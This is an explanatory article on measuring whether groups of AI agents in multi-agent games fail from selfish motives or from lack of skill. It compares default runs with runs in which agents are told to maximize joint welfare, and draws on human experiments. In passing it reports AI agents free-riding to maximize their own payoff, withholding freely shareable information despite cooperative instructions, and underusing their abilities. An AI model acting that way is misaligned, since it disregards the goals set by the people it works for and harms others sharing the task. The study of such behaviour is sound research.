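# Instructed-cooperation ceilings: testing whether AI agents could have reached the outcome they missed

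## Two explanations for a failed outcome

An instructed-cooperation ceiling is the total payoff that a group of AI agents reaches when the experimenter tells every member to maximize that total. Researchers compare it with the total that the same agents reach under their ordinary instructions. This helps determine whether a group that did badly was unwilling or unable to do better.

The agents are mostly large language models, programs that learn from text and answer written prompts. In a typical experiment, several of them play a game over many rounds. Each agent reads the rules and the history of play, sometimes exchanges messages with the others, and replies with a move. The experimenter then scores the group's outcome, usually by its joint welfare, which is the sum of all agents' payoffs. "Welfare" here refers to how far the members of a group achieve their objectives, not to their wellbeing.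 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, uses the word in this sense.

### Three environments

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies shared resources in a simulation called GovSim, which includes a fishery as one example of a commons. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and then the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches ten tons a month, the fish last indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishing ends.

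*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) adapts the bargaining game Deal or No Deal for language models. Two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls), and each has private point values for them. After a conversation, each player submits a proposed division. If the proposals are incompatible, both score zero. Joint welfare is highest when every object goes to the player who values it more, and the players can find that division only by learning something about each other's values.

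Overcooked-AI tests coordination by having agents play cooks in a small video-game kitchen, where they prepare and serve dishes for a shared score. Researchers call this a common-interest task because all the agents gain or lose together, so no cook can benefit by defecting (taking a private gain that hurts the group). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that any failure in such a game is a failure of coordination ability.

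That conclusion doesn't follow for the lake, because the lake is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. An agent that lands fifteen tons instead of ten keeps all five extra tons, but the lost regrowth reduces a stock that five agents share. Deal or No Deal lies in between. Both players want an agreement, but each wants a different one and has some reason to mislead the other about what it values.

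### Why a low score is ambiguous

When a group in a social dilemma scores badly, the natural suspicion is selfishness, and some experiments seem to bear it out. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of the group, whatever each had put in. An agent that contributes *c* tokens to a group of *N* members, whose contributions add up to *C*, therefore earns

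(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × *C* / *N*.

With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor, so selfish agents keep all their tokens.

The agents also chose between two groups at the start of each round. In one group, members could afterwards reward or punish each other using a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. Counting the allowance, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes, which gives the seven agents a joint welfare of 364 or 280.

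Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In their figures, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (% of decisions) | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | conventional | 18.71 | 0 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | conventional | 14.88 | 0 | 41.40 |
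| DeepSeek-V3 | conventional | 14.34 | 0 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 13.71 | 0 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.57 | 29.5 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.07 | 0 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.28 | 7.2 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.24 | 51.4 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.39 | 69.3 | 39.83 |

OpenAI's o1-mini contributed less than half as much as any of the conventional models. Two other reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort, contributed just under half as much as Llama, while o3-mini at higher effort contributed more than that. The agents' written justifications suggest that motive explains the low contributions. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff" and called free-riding the optimal strategy. When the experimenters raised the multiplier from 1.6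 to 2.5, o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.43 tokens, though they ran that variant only once. This result is consistent with the same explanation, because each token still returned just 0.36 to its contributor, so an agent that understood the game and cared only about its own payoff would have kept free-riding.

Even so, the case is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. The prompts also gave agents no goal. The prompt for choosing a group told them to reason deeply about the best strategy, without specifying for whom it should be best. An agent that free-rode may have thought the task was about its own payoff, and the experiment cannot show what it would have done if told otherwise.

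A group can contribute a fair amount and still earn less than if nobody had contributed. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned less, at 36.95 tokens a round, which is also below the 40 that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Punishment is the most likely reason, because each punishment token destroys four, while rewards only move tokens between agents. The 36.95 figure comes from a single run.

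An innocent explanation is easier to construct in the fishery. Suppose that all five agents take twelve tons a month instead of ten. In the first month they land 60 tons, leaving 40, and the stock recovers to 80. In the second they land 60 more, leaving 20, and the stock recovers to 40. In the third they ask for more than the lake holds and empty it. They have caught 160 tons in total, where ten tons each would have brought 600 over the simulation's twelve months. The same catches would result if each agent wanted slightly more than its share and counted on the others' restraint, or if each miscalculated the regrowth, for example by assuming that the whole stock doubled and not just the fish left after the catch. Miscalculation was plausible for the models of 2024. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest with no group to deal with, none picked the sustainable amount more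 than 30% of the time.

The harmony game shows more clearly that defection can be a mistake. In this two-player game, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other one does, so generous and selfish agents should both cooperate in every round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), and they cooperated only about 60% of the time. Some of their explanations focused on matching the other player's move, as though the game were a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. The newer reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, so gross misunderstanding of a two-option game seems to be a problem of the older generation. This result doesn't show that current models can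 work out a good joint plan in a longer game with hidden information, which requires much more than reading a payoff table.

Evidence from newer models also suggests that differences in cooperation have little to do with basic skill. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. Their scores in coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning capability did. The exact spread should be treated with some caution because the frontier models played each game only once per opponent and faced only scripted opponents, while the smaller models also played one another, but a gap this wide is still hard to explain by competence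 alone.

High contributions are ambiguous too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players, with 40 units each, contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the experimenters set. Four of the five models contributed even when that probability was zero and there was nothing to protect against. A player that contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, then loses half its endowment, and joint welfare falls by the same amount. These agents look cooperative if we measure contributions, even though their contributions reduce joint welfare. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, most of the models cut their zero-risk contributions, so at least part of the waste depended on how they interpreted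 their goal.

### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues name two ways agents fail to cooperate. Miscoordination arises when agents have the same clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Conflict arises when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing a lake until it is empty all count as conflict in this sense.

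In their example of miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both copies were trying to let the vehicle through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. A pair without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Neither copy had anything to gain from blocking the road, so a fine for blocking it would not have helped. They needed a common rule, or a way to tell each other which side they were about to take.

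Hammond and colleagues therefore propose different remedies for the two problems. They suggest reducing miscoordination through better communication protocols, shared conventions and agents that predict one another more accurately. They suggest addressing conflict by changing goals and incentives, through payments or penalties that make cooperation worthwhile, ways to make promises credible, training that favours cooperative dispositions, and outside rules for agents. They expect miscoordination to tend to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but conflict may get worse because a more capable agent can also pursue its own interest more effectively. Someone who mistakes a conflict for a skills problem might therefore wait for a better model, only to find that it free-rides more effectively.

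These categories do not fully establish what went wrong in a given run, because they sort failures by the agents' goals rather than by the cause of the loss. The five fishing agents each collect their own catch, so their objectives differ, and the collapse of the lake counts as conflict even if all five were trying to preserve it and misjudged the regrowth. The right remedy depends on the cause. Agents that miscalculate need a better forecast or a calculator, and a penalty for overfishing will not correct their error. Agents that overfish knowingly need a different remedy, because they already have the forecast.

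### The test

One way to find the cause is to change only the agents' goals. The experimenter first runs the environment with the agents' ordinary or self-interested instructions (the default run). The second run keeps the same models, rules, information and number of rounds, but the experimenter tells every agent to maximize joint welfare (the instructed run). The joint welfare of the instructed run is the instructed ceiling, an estimate of what these agents can reach when they are all trying to. If it is far above the default result, the agents were able to do better and their goals prevented it. If the instructed run does about as badly as the default run, and the rules allow a much better outcome, it is more likely that the agents could not find that outcome or could not carry it out together.

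In the fishery, agents that took twelve tons out of greed should drop to ten once they are told to work for the group, and the fish stock should survive. Agents that took twelve because they misjudged how fast the fish regrow will probably take twelve again, and the stock will collapse in the third month as before. This reading assumes that the instruction replaces the agents' other motives, and sometimes it does not. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models told to maximize the group's revenue still withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves.

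## How the comparison divides the loss

The test compares three amounts of joint welfare. W_D is what the group earns in the default run, and W_C, the instructed ceiling, is what it earns in the instructed run. W* is the best achievable outcome, meaning the highest joint welfare that the rules of the environment and the agents' information allow. The group's loss is W* − W_D. Subtracting W_C and adding it back splits the loss in two:

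W* − W_D = (W* − W_C) + (W_C − W_D)

The first term, W* − W_C, is the competence shortfall, the part of the loss that remains when the experimenter tells the agents to cooperate. The second, W_C − W_D, is the motive shortfall, the part that disappears under that instruction. The equation holds for any three numbers, so it is not evidence by itself. Whether the two terms actually measure competence and motive depends on how the experiment went.

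### An invented fishery

Suppose a lake starts with 100 tons of fish and, as in GovSim, the fish left after each harvest double, up to 100 tons. The agents know that fishing stops after twelve months.

Every fish the agents catch comes either from the original 100 tons or from regrowth. The lake can gain at most 50 tons in a month, which happens when they leave 50. Leaving less gives fewer fish to breed, and leaving more gives the stock less room to grow before it reaches the 100-ton limit. There are eleven regrowths between the twelve catches, so the maximum total catch is 100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons. The agents reach it by taking 50 tons a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last, when there is no later catch to leave fish for. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a commons game with the same kind of optimum, in which agents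 show restraint in every round except the last and then extract everything.

In the default run, the agents take 50 tons in each of the first two months, then 60, 60 and the remaining 40. The lake is empty after five months, and W_D is 260. In the instructed run, they never endanger the stock but are too cautious. They take 40 tons in eight months and 50 in the other four, including the last, so W_C is 520.

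The loss is 650 − 260 = 390 tons, of which 130 tons is competence shortfall and 260 tons is motive shortfall. According to the catch records, the agents lost the 130 tons by giving up ten tons in each of the eight cautious months and leaving 50 tons in the lake at the end.

### What the possible patterns support

Willis and colleagues ran the same games under selfish and cooperative goals, so their results illustrate some of these patterns. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a player with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, using four synonyms for each. The same model turned each strategy into code, and groups of 4 to 256 of these programs played for 20 rounds. An all-Selfish group corresponds to a default run and an all-Collective group to an instructed run, although a word like "altruistic" is vaguer than an instruction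 to maximize the total. Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, which is joint welfare rescaled so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

A high W_C with a low W_D is the clearest evidence that motive was the problem. In the commons game, all-Collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every group size, while groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew. These models could write strategies that preserved the resource, so teaching them more about regrowth would probably have helped little.

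If agents score low both under their original goals and when told to cooperate, a lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation. GPT-4 showed this pattern in a small baseline test in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. When each player was told to maximize its own points, they averaged 4.3 each, or 8.6 together. When told to maximize the sum of both scores, they averaged 8.8 together. The highest possible average was 15, so the loss of 6.4 points splits into 6.2 for competence and 0.2 for motive.

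When both scores are high, there is little loss to explain. Gemini's strategies earned good joint welfare in the public goods game even when all of them were Selfish. That doesn't mean Gemini is safe to use in other environments, because a selfish player in a repeated game may contribute only to keep the others contributing. In the commons game, Gemini's all-Collective groups of 64 players reached only 50% efficiency.

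W_C can also fall below W_D. Suppose the fishing agents ordinarily take eight tons each per month, but interpret an instruction to work for the group as a call for conservation and take only six. W_D is then 480 and W_C is 360. The loss of 170 tons splits into a competence shortfall of 290 and a motive shortfall of −120. The agents probably confused joint welfare with generosity or restraint, as in the zero-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, where contributions only wasted money. A negative motive shortfall doesn't mean that selfishness is good for the group.

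In the collective-risk game used by Willis and colleagues, a default group with mixed attitudes could outscore an instructed one. Everyone receives two points in a round if at least half the group contributes, and each player who does not contribute keeps one extra point. With 64 players, the total is highest, at 160 points a round, when exactly 32 contribute, and it falls to 128 if all 64 do. The models did best when about half the strategies were Collective, and all-Collective groups contributed too much. The players were anonymous and could not communicate, which made it hard to settle who should not contribute.

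### From failure to incompetence

A low W_C invites the conclusion that the agents tried, failed and therefore lacked the skill. This conclusion rests on four premises.

The comparison works only if the instruction replaced the agents' earlier motive. This doesn't always happen, since some agents withheld free information despite their instructions. Gemini's 50% in the commons game may also reflect an attitude prompt that changed its strategies too little. The distance between its average Collective and average Selfish strategy was only 0.6 times the typical spread within a set, compared with 1.4 for GPT. But Claude's distance was only 0.7 and its Collective groups did well, so a small distance doesn't prove that the prompt failed.

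Only the goal may change between the two runs, but a new goal means a new prompt, which can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with goals. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, untrained GPT-3.5 made errors such as submitting invalid proposals in 14% of games when each player pursued its own points, and in 56% when both pursued their combined points. Five consecutive errors ended a game with zero points for both players, which happened in 1% of games under the selfish goal and 22% under the shared one. Newer models make fewer such errors, but an experimenter should still count them separately in each run to avoid mistaking a formatting problem caused by the new prompt for an inability to negotiate.

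The agents must also use the skill they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this with single agents, so no conflict of interest could interfere. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. An agent could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The experimenters first recorded how accurately each model estimated a height when that was its only task. They then simulated the tower it would build if it took the same care in the larger task. If *R* is the model's actual score, *R*₀ the score from choosing blocks at random and *R*_c the simulated score, their measure of goal-directedness is

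(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀).

A value of 1 means that the model made full use of its ability, even if that ability was poor. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of this on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but they stayed well below what full use of its ability would have produced.

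Fishing agents might likewise be able to calculate the regrowth but not bother, and the fish they lost would count as competence shortfall even though they had the skill. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take an unskilled agent for an unmotivated one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore supplements behavioural tests by looking in a model's internal activations for its plans and its beliefs about the environment.

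Finally, the agents' information must have allowed a better result. If the fishing agents don't know that the twelfth month is the last, leaving 50 tons in the lake isn't a mistake. The best they can then do is catch 50 tons every month, or 600 in total. The loss shrinks to 340 tons and the competence shortfall to 80, though the agents did nothing differently. The choice of W* therefore partly determines how incompetent a group appears.

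### Success proves more than failure

If the instructed run reaches 650 tons, the agents have shown that they can produce the best outcome with the skills, information and messages available to them, at least when all of them are told to cooperate. This conclusion hardly depends on whether the instruction replaced their motives or on whether they tried as hard as they could.

Agents that fail even when instructed to cooperate may still be capable of reaching the outcome, since a clearer instruction or more time to reason might have changed the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

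The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, because W_C is a lower estimate of what the agents could reach together. The competence shortfall calculated from it is therefore likely to be too large. If a better-worded instruction raised the catch from 520 tons to 600, the competence shortfall would fall from 130 to 50 and the motive shortfall would rise from 260 to 340, even though the agents' ability had not changed.

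Failure is even weaker evidence when there are few runs. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of inability as a statistical test of whether the true success rate is below some threshold, given the number of trials and successes. They find that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative claims.

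In the same way, an instructed group that could save the lake 45% of the time would still see it collapse in all of five independent runs with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Ruling out even a 10% success rate by the same standard takes 29 runs without a success. One success shows that the outcome is possible, but it may have been luck, and further runs are needed to show how often the group can repeat it.

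### Why the split is not a division of causes

We could attribute two thirds of the fishery's loss to bad motives and the remaining third to poor skill only if the effects of motive and skill simply added up. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) explains the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

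Skill and motive can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the experimenter gives the fishing agents a tool that forecasts the stock perfectly for any planned catch. Willing cooperators use it to find the 650-ton plan. Selfish agents use it to see the collapse coming, and each tries to take its fish before the others do. They catch 50 tons in each of the first two months and all 100 in the third. The invented results form a two-by-two table of joint welfare in tons:

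| | Self-interested goal | Told to maximize joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasting tool | 260 | 520 |
| Forecasting tool | 200 | 650 |

The original comparison changes the goal first, which adds 260 tons to the catch, and then supplies the missing skill, which adds 130. If the experimenter supplies the tool first, the catch falls by 60 tons, and changing the goal afterwards adds 450. Both routes lead from 260 tons to 650, but the contributions of motive and skill depend on the order. The competence shortfall of 130 tons measures how much better forecasting would help agents that already want to cooperate. It doesn't measure the tool's effect on agents as they ordinarily behave, whose catch it reduces in this example.

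An experimenter can detect this dependence, which statisticians call an interaction, by running all four combinations and comparing the effect of the tool under each goal:

(650 − 520) − (200 − 260) = 190 tons.

A result near zero would mean that the tool helped about equally under either goal, so the order would make little difference. Each cell needs several runs, because an apparent interaction can arise by chance. The tool should be identical under both goals. A stronger model is a poor substitute for the tool, because models differ in how willing they are to cooperate as well as in skill. Even a clean result holds only for the conditions tested. Lewontin makes the same point about genes and environments, whose apparent contributions depend on which ones a population contains.

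*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* comes close to this design by comparing a selfish goal and a shared one before and after training. Copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games against each other, the experimenters trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average, and they repeated this up to ten times. Joint scores rose from 0.8 to 11.6 under the selfish goal and from 0.7 to 12.1 under the shared one. The gains of 10.8 and 11.4 points suggest almost no interaction between goal and training.

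The quality of the deals, however, improved more under the shared goal. The share of games that ended in a deal on the Pareto frontier rose from 5.8% to 89.6% under that goal, but only from 2.2% to 46.0% under the selfish one. The total scores don't show this difference because the selfish pairs reached agreement slightly more often, in 96.4% of games against 91.0%. Whether skill and motive interact can therefore depend on the measure used. The design also has a flaw, since each goal had its own training and the two trained models may have learned different skills.

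*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a much larger interaction, though it varies two parts of the agents' job instead of two goals. Agents needed information from one another to complete tasks. The experimenters automated the requests for information, the replies, both or neither. With neither automated, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50.4% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly. Automating only the replies raised this to 92.1%, automating only the requests lowered it to 17.2%, and automating both raised it to 100%. Automating the requests therefore lowered the result by 33.2 points when the agents still had to reply themselves, but raised it by 7.9 points when the replies were automated.

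## Human experiments that separated motive from misunderstanding

Economists and psychologists had trouble telling motive from misunderstanding in people long before anyone ran these games with language models. Some gave one person sole control of a resource, so a conflict of interest couldn't explain overuse. Others made cooperation pointless and measured how much people cooperated anyway. Psychologists also told people what motive to adopt, which is the closest human precedent for the instructed run.

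### One owner, no rivals

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Each person had exclusive rights to the stock in their own simulation, so no rival could take the fish they left behind. They still overinvested, building an average overcapacity of 60%, and reduced the stock to an average of 15% below its optimal level. Moxnes points out that Norwegian and other fisheries had shown a similar combination of oversized fleets and tough quotas in the preceding decades.

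Moxnes's explanation is misperception of feedback, meaning that people misjudge how their decisions will later affect them through the system. An untouched stock yields large catches at first, but these are a poor guide to how many boats it can support permanently. By the time catches fall, the manager has already bought the boats. In the later *Challenges for sustainability*, Moxnes (2023) describes a "wait and see" heuristic that leads to overinvestment and depletion in this way.

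If misperception is the cause, better information should help even if people's motives stay the same, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes had people set reindeer quotas in a district where earlier overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen. All of them erred towards over-exploitation. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated a later version of the task and added an interactive program that let people explore how lichen grows. Its participants misjudged the dynamics less than earlier participants had, even on their first attempt. In the 2023 experiment, expert advice also improved management, but most of the benefit disappeared when people also received misleading advice in favour of waiting.

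Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, measured the value of information more exactly. Their 121 participants each made 100 decisions about how much to take from a private stock of 1,000 units. The instructions didn't mention fish, in case pity affected the choices. A stock of *x* units left after a harvest grew by

1.5*x*(1 − *x*/1000),

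which is highest, at 375 units, when 500 remain. The best plan is therefore to take 500 units at once, 375 in each of the next 98 periods, and the remaining 875 at the end, for a total of 38,125. Hey and colleagues varied whether participants had an on-screen forecast of regrowth and whether the stock figure they saw was accurate or off by up to 25%. Average harvests, as a percentage of the maximum, were:

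| | Accurate stock figure | Noisy stock figure |
|---|---|---|
| Regrowth forecast | 87% | 73% |
| No forecast | 66% | 40% |

The forecast added 21 points when the stock figure was accurate and 33 when it was noisy, though the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Missing information explains only part of why people with neither the forecast nor an accurate stock figure averaged 40%. Hey and colleagues simulated a cautious strategy that learned from experience under the same conditions, and it averaged 85%. So about 15 of the 60 points these people lost were due to what they could not know, and about 45 were due to poor use of what they could have learned.

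Participants also made the unexpected mistake of harvesting too little, so misunderstanding can look like restraint as well as greed. First harvests were too small in all four conditions, and 27 of the 30 people with neither aid kept the stock too high for most of the experiment. Even in the last period, when participants were told that they could take nothing afterwards, only about half emptied the stock. Moxnes's managers may have overexploited their fishery because they had to commit to a fleet, whereas these participants could change their harvest freely.

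*Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* (2016) compared people managing a resource alone with pairs sharing one twice as large. Most people were far from the optimal strategy even when alone. Cooperative people let the resource grow even when they had nobody to share it with, so solo results reflect social motives as well as skill. Overharvesting was more common in pairs, especially when participants were selfish and understood the instructions poorly, which is some evidence that selfishness and misunderstanding each strengthen the other's effect.

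Sole ownership removes both the conflict of interest and the need to agree with anyone. Someone who manages a fishery well alone might still be unable to coordinate with four partners. Similarly, when one AI agent does the whole task well, that doesn't show that several agents could have coordinated to do it.

### Cooperation with nothing to gain

In a standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. Nobody can contribute less, so every mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to find out how much of this apparent generosity came from confusion.

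His 120 economics students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Each student had 60 tokens per round. Students earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned half a cent for every member of the group. In the Regular condition, students received what they earned. In the Rank condition, they received between 65 and 95 cents a round, depending on how their earnings ranked within the group. These prizes always added up to four dollars, so contributing could no longer make the group richer. The surest way to a high rank was to contribute nothing. A third condition, RegRank, showed students their rank but paid them their ordinary earnings.

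| Condition | Share of tokens contributed | Decisions to contribute anything |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| RegRank | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributed the contributions that people still made in the Rank condition to confusion. He attributed the difference between RegRank and Rank to kindness, because the two conditions differed only in the method of payment. The difference between Regular and RegRank could come from either, since seeing the rankings might clear up a misunderstanding or make people more competitive. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of decisions to contribute and kindness for 43%, with 23% unclassified. Kindness therefore explains between 43% and 67% of these decisions.

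Andreoni summarized cooperation as about half kindness and half confusion, but this depends on counting decisions. If we count tokens instead, the share he could firmly attribute to kindness drops to about 21%, because showing people their rank cut contributions by almost half. Confusion also faded quickly, from explaining 81% of decisions to contribute in the first round to only 14% in the last. The classification had errors too. One student in the Rank condition began giving away all his tokens to "give others a chance", and the method counted him as confused.

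Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced human partners with computers instead of changing the prizes. Of their 52 students, 20 played in ordinary groups of four and 32 each played with three computers. In each round, the three computers together contributed three quarters of the average total in the four-person human groups, which is what three average human partners would have given. In the first round, the human groups contributed 124 tokens on average, so the computers contributed 93. Before each decision, the experimenters told the student how much the computers would give and that nothing the student did could change it.

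Students grouped with computers contributed 28.6% of their tokens, even though contributing cost them money and helped no other player. Students in human groups contributed 52.8%. Houser and Kurzban divided the first figure by the second and attributed 54% of ordinary contributions to confusion.

The two experiments led to different explanations of why contributions decline over time. Andreoni suggested that people who had understood the game tried to cooperate and gave up when others did not. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers and only from 62% to 51% with people, so they concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole drop. Subtracting the computer figures from the human ones to isolate social motives assumes equal confusion in both conditions. It also implies that socially motivated contributions rose from 16 to 37 points. Some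 of those contributions may have been selfish, because the human groups stayed together for all ten rounds and a student could contribute just to keep the others contributing.

### The dispute over confusion

Houser and Kurzban thought Andreoni's design exaggerated confusion and theirs understated it, because telling students the computers' contributions made the incentives clearer. Both designs produced estimates of about half, which is somewhat reassuring. But a student might also give to computers to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenter money, and Houser and Kurzban would have counted that as confusion.

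*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* found that people in a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel. This raises a further doubt about computer partners. However, the experimenters told participants nothing about how the computer worked, whereas Houser and Kurzban explained that theirs could not respond.

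More recent experiments have not settled how much confusion matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made participants pass a quiz before playing, and afterwards judged that no more than 4% misunderstood the game. People contributed more with humans than with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms explain much of what they gave to computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second study passed the quiz but then got another basic question wrong. Participants were asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute (it does not).

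Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the experiment had no comparison group with a simpler quiz. They also cite evidence that people misunderstand both which choice is best for themselves and which is best for the group. Misunderstanding what is best for the group matters more for an instructed run, because an agent cannot maximize joint welfare if it doesn't know what increases it.

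A direct way to test the confusion account is to explain the game and see whether behaviour changes. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximized individual and group income, and found no significant effect on contributions. If confusion produced half of all cooperation, we would expect the explanation to reduce contributions noticeably, unless people ignored the explanation. But *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* found that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, as we would expect if confused, selfish people were learning to play. Confusion is clearly common in these games, but the estimate that it produces half of cooperation depends too much on the method to carry over to other games, let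 alone to AI agents.

### Telling people what to want

In *The Effect of Motivational Orientation upon Trust and Suspicion*, Deutsch (1960) assigned motives to players of a prisoner's dilemma. He told some to care about their partner's winnings as well as their own, some to care only about their own, and some to try to beat their partner. Players told to care about both mostly cooperated, and those told to win mostly did not. How players behaved when told to care only about their own winnings depended more on circumstances, such as whether they could communicate.

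In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative player can easily see which move is cooperative, but negotiators must also discover a good deal. In *Development of Integrative Solutions in Bilateral Negotiation*, Pruitt and Lewis (1975) assigned motives to pairs acting as buyer and seller of several goods. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) combined 28 studies in *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation*. Negotiators who cared about both sides solved more problems together and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but not when they had little resistance to yielding. Cooperative instructions alone were therefore not enough to produce good deals. Two considerate people with modest demands may accept the first fair compromise and miss a trade that would have given both more.

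The designs differ in what they leave in place:

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | The resource and its dynamics | One person receives the whole benefit | Nobody needs to coordinate |
| Pay by rank | Human partners and the selfish best choice | Contributing cannot enrich the group | People may become more competitive |
| Computer partners | The player's own payoff rule | Contributing helps no other player | The incentives may be easier to see |
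| Assigned motive | Partners, payoffs and the need to coordinate | The goal people are told to pursue | People may misread or ignore the goal |

Of these methods, only assigning a motive leaves the whole group task intact, so it comes closest to measuring what a willing group can do. It also depends the most on participants accepting the assigned goal. Participants who take home real money have a reason to pursue that money whatever the instructions say, and the experimenter sees their choices but can't directly see which goal they are pursuing.

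## Writing the instruction and checking that it worked

Language models don't keep any winnings, so money gives them no reason to depart from an assigned goal. But they have to understand the goal, and it has to compete with habits from training. The way an experimenter gives agents a cooperative motive therefore affects what the instructed run measures.

### Five ways to set a cooperative motive

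The most direct instruction states a goal, such as "maximize the total payoff of all agents". This names the quantity the experimenter will score and leaves the agents to work out how to raise it. A goal that names something else can mislead them. In one condition of *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models that judged other players' behaviour had the goal of maximizing cooperation. More cooperation usually means more joint welfare, but Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game is an exception.

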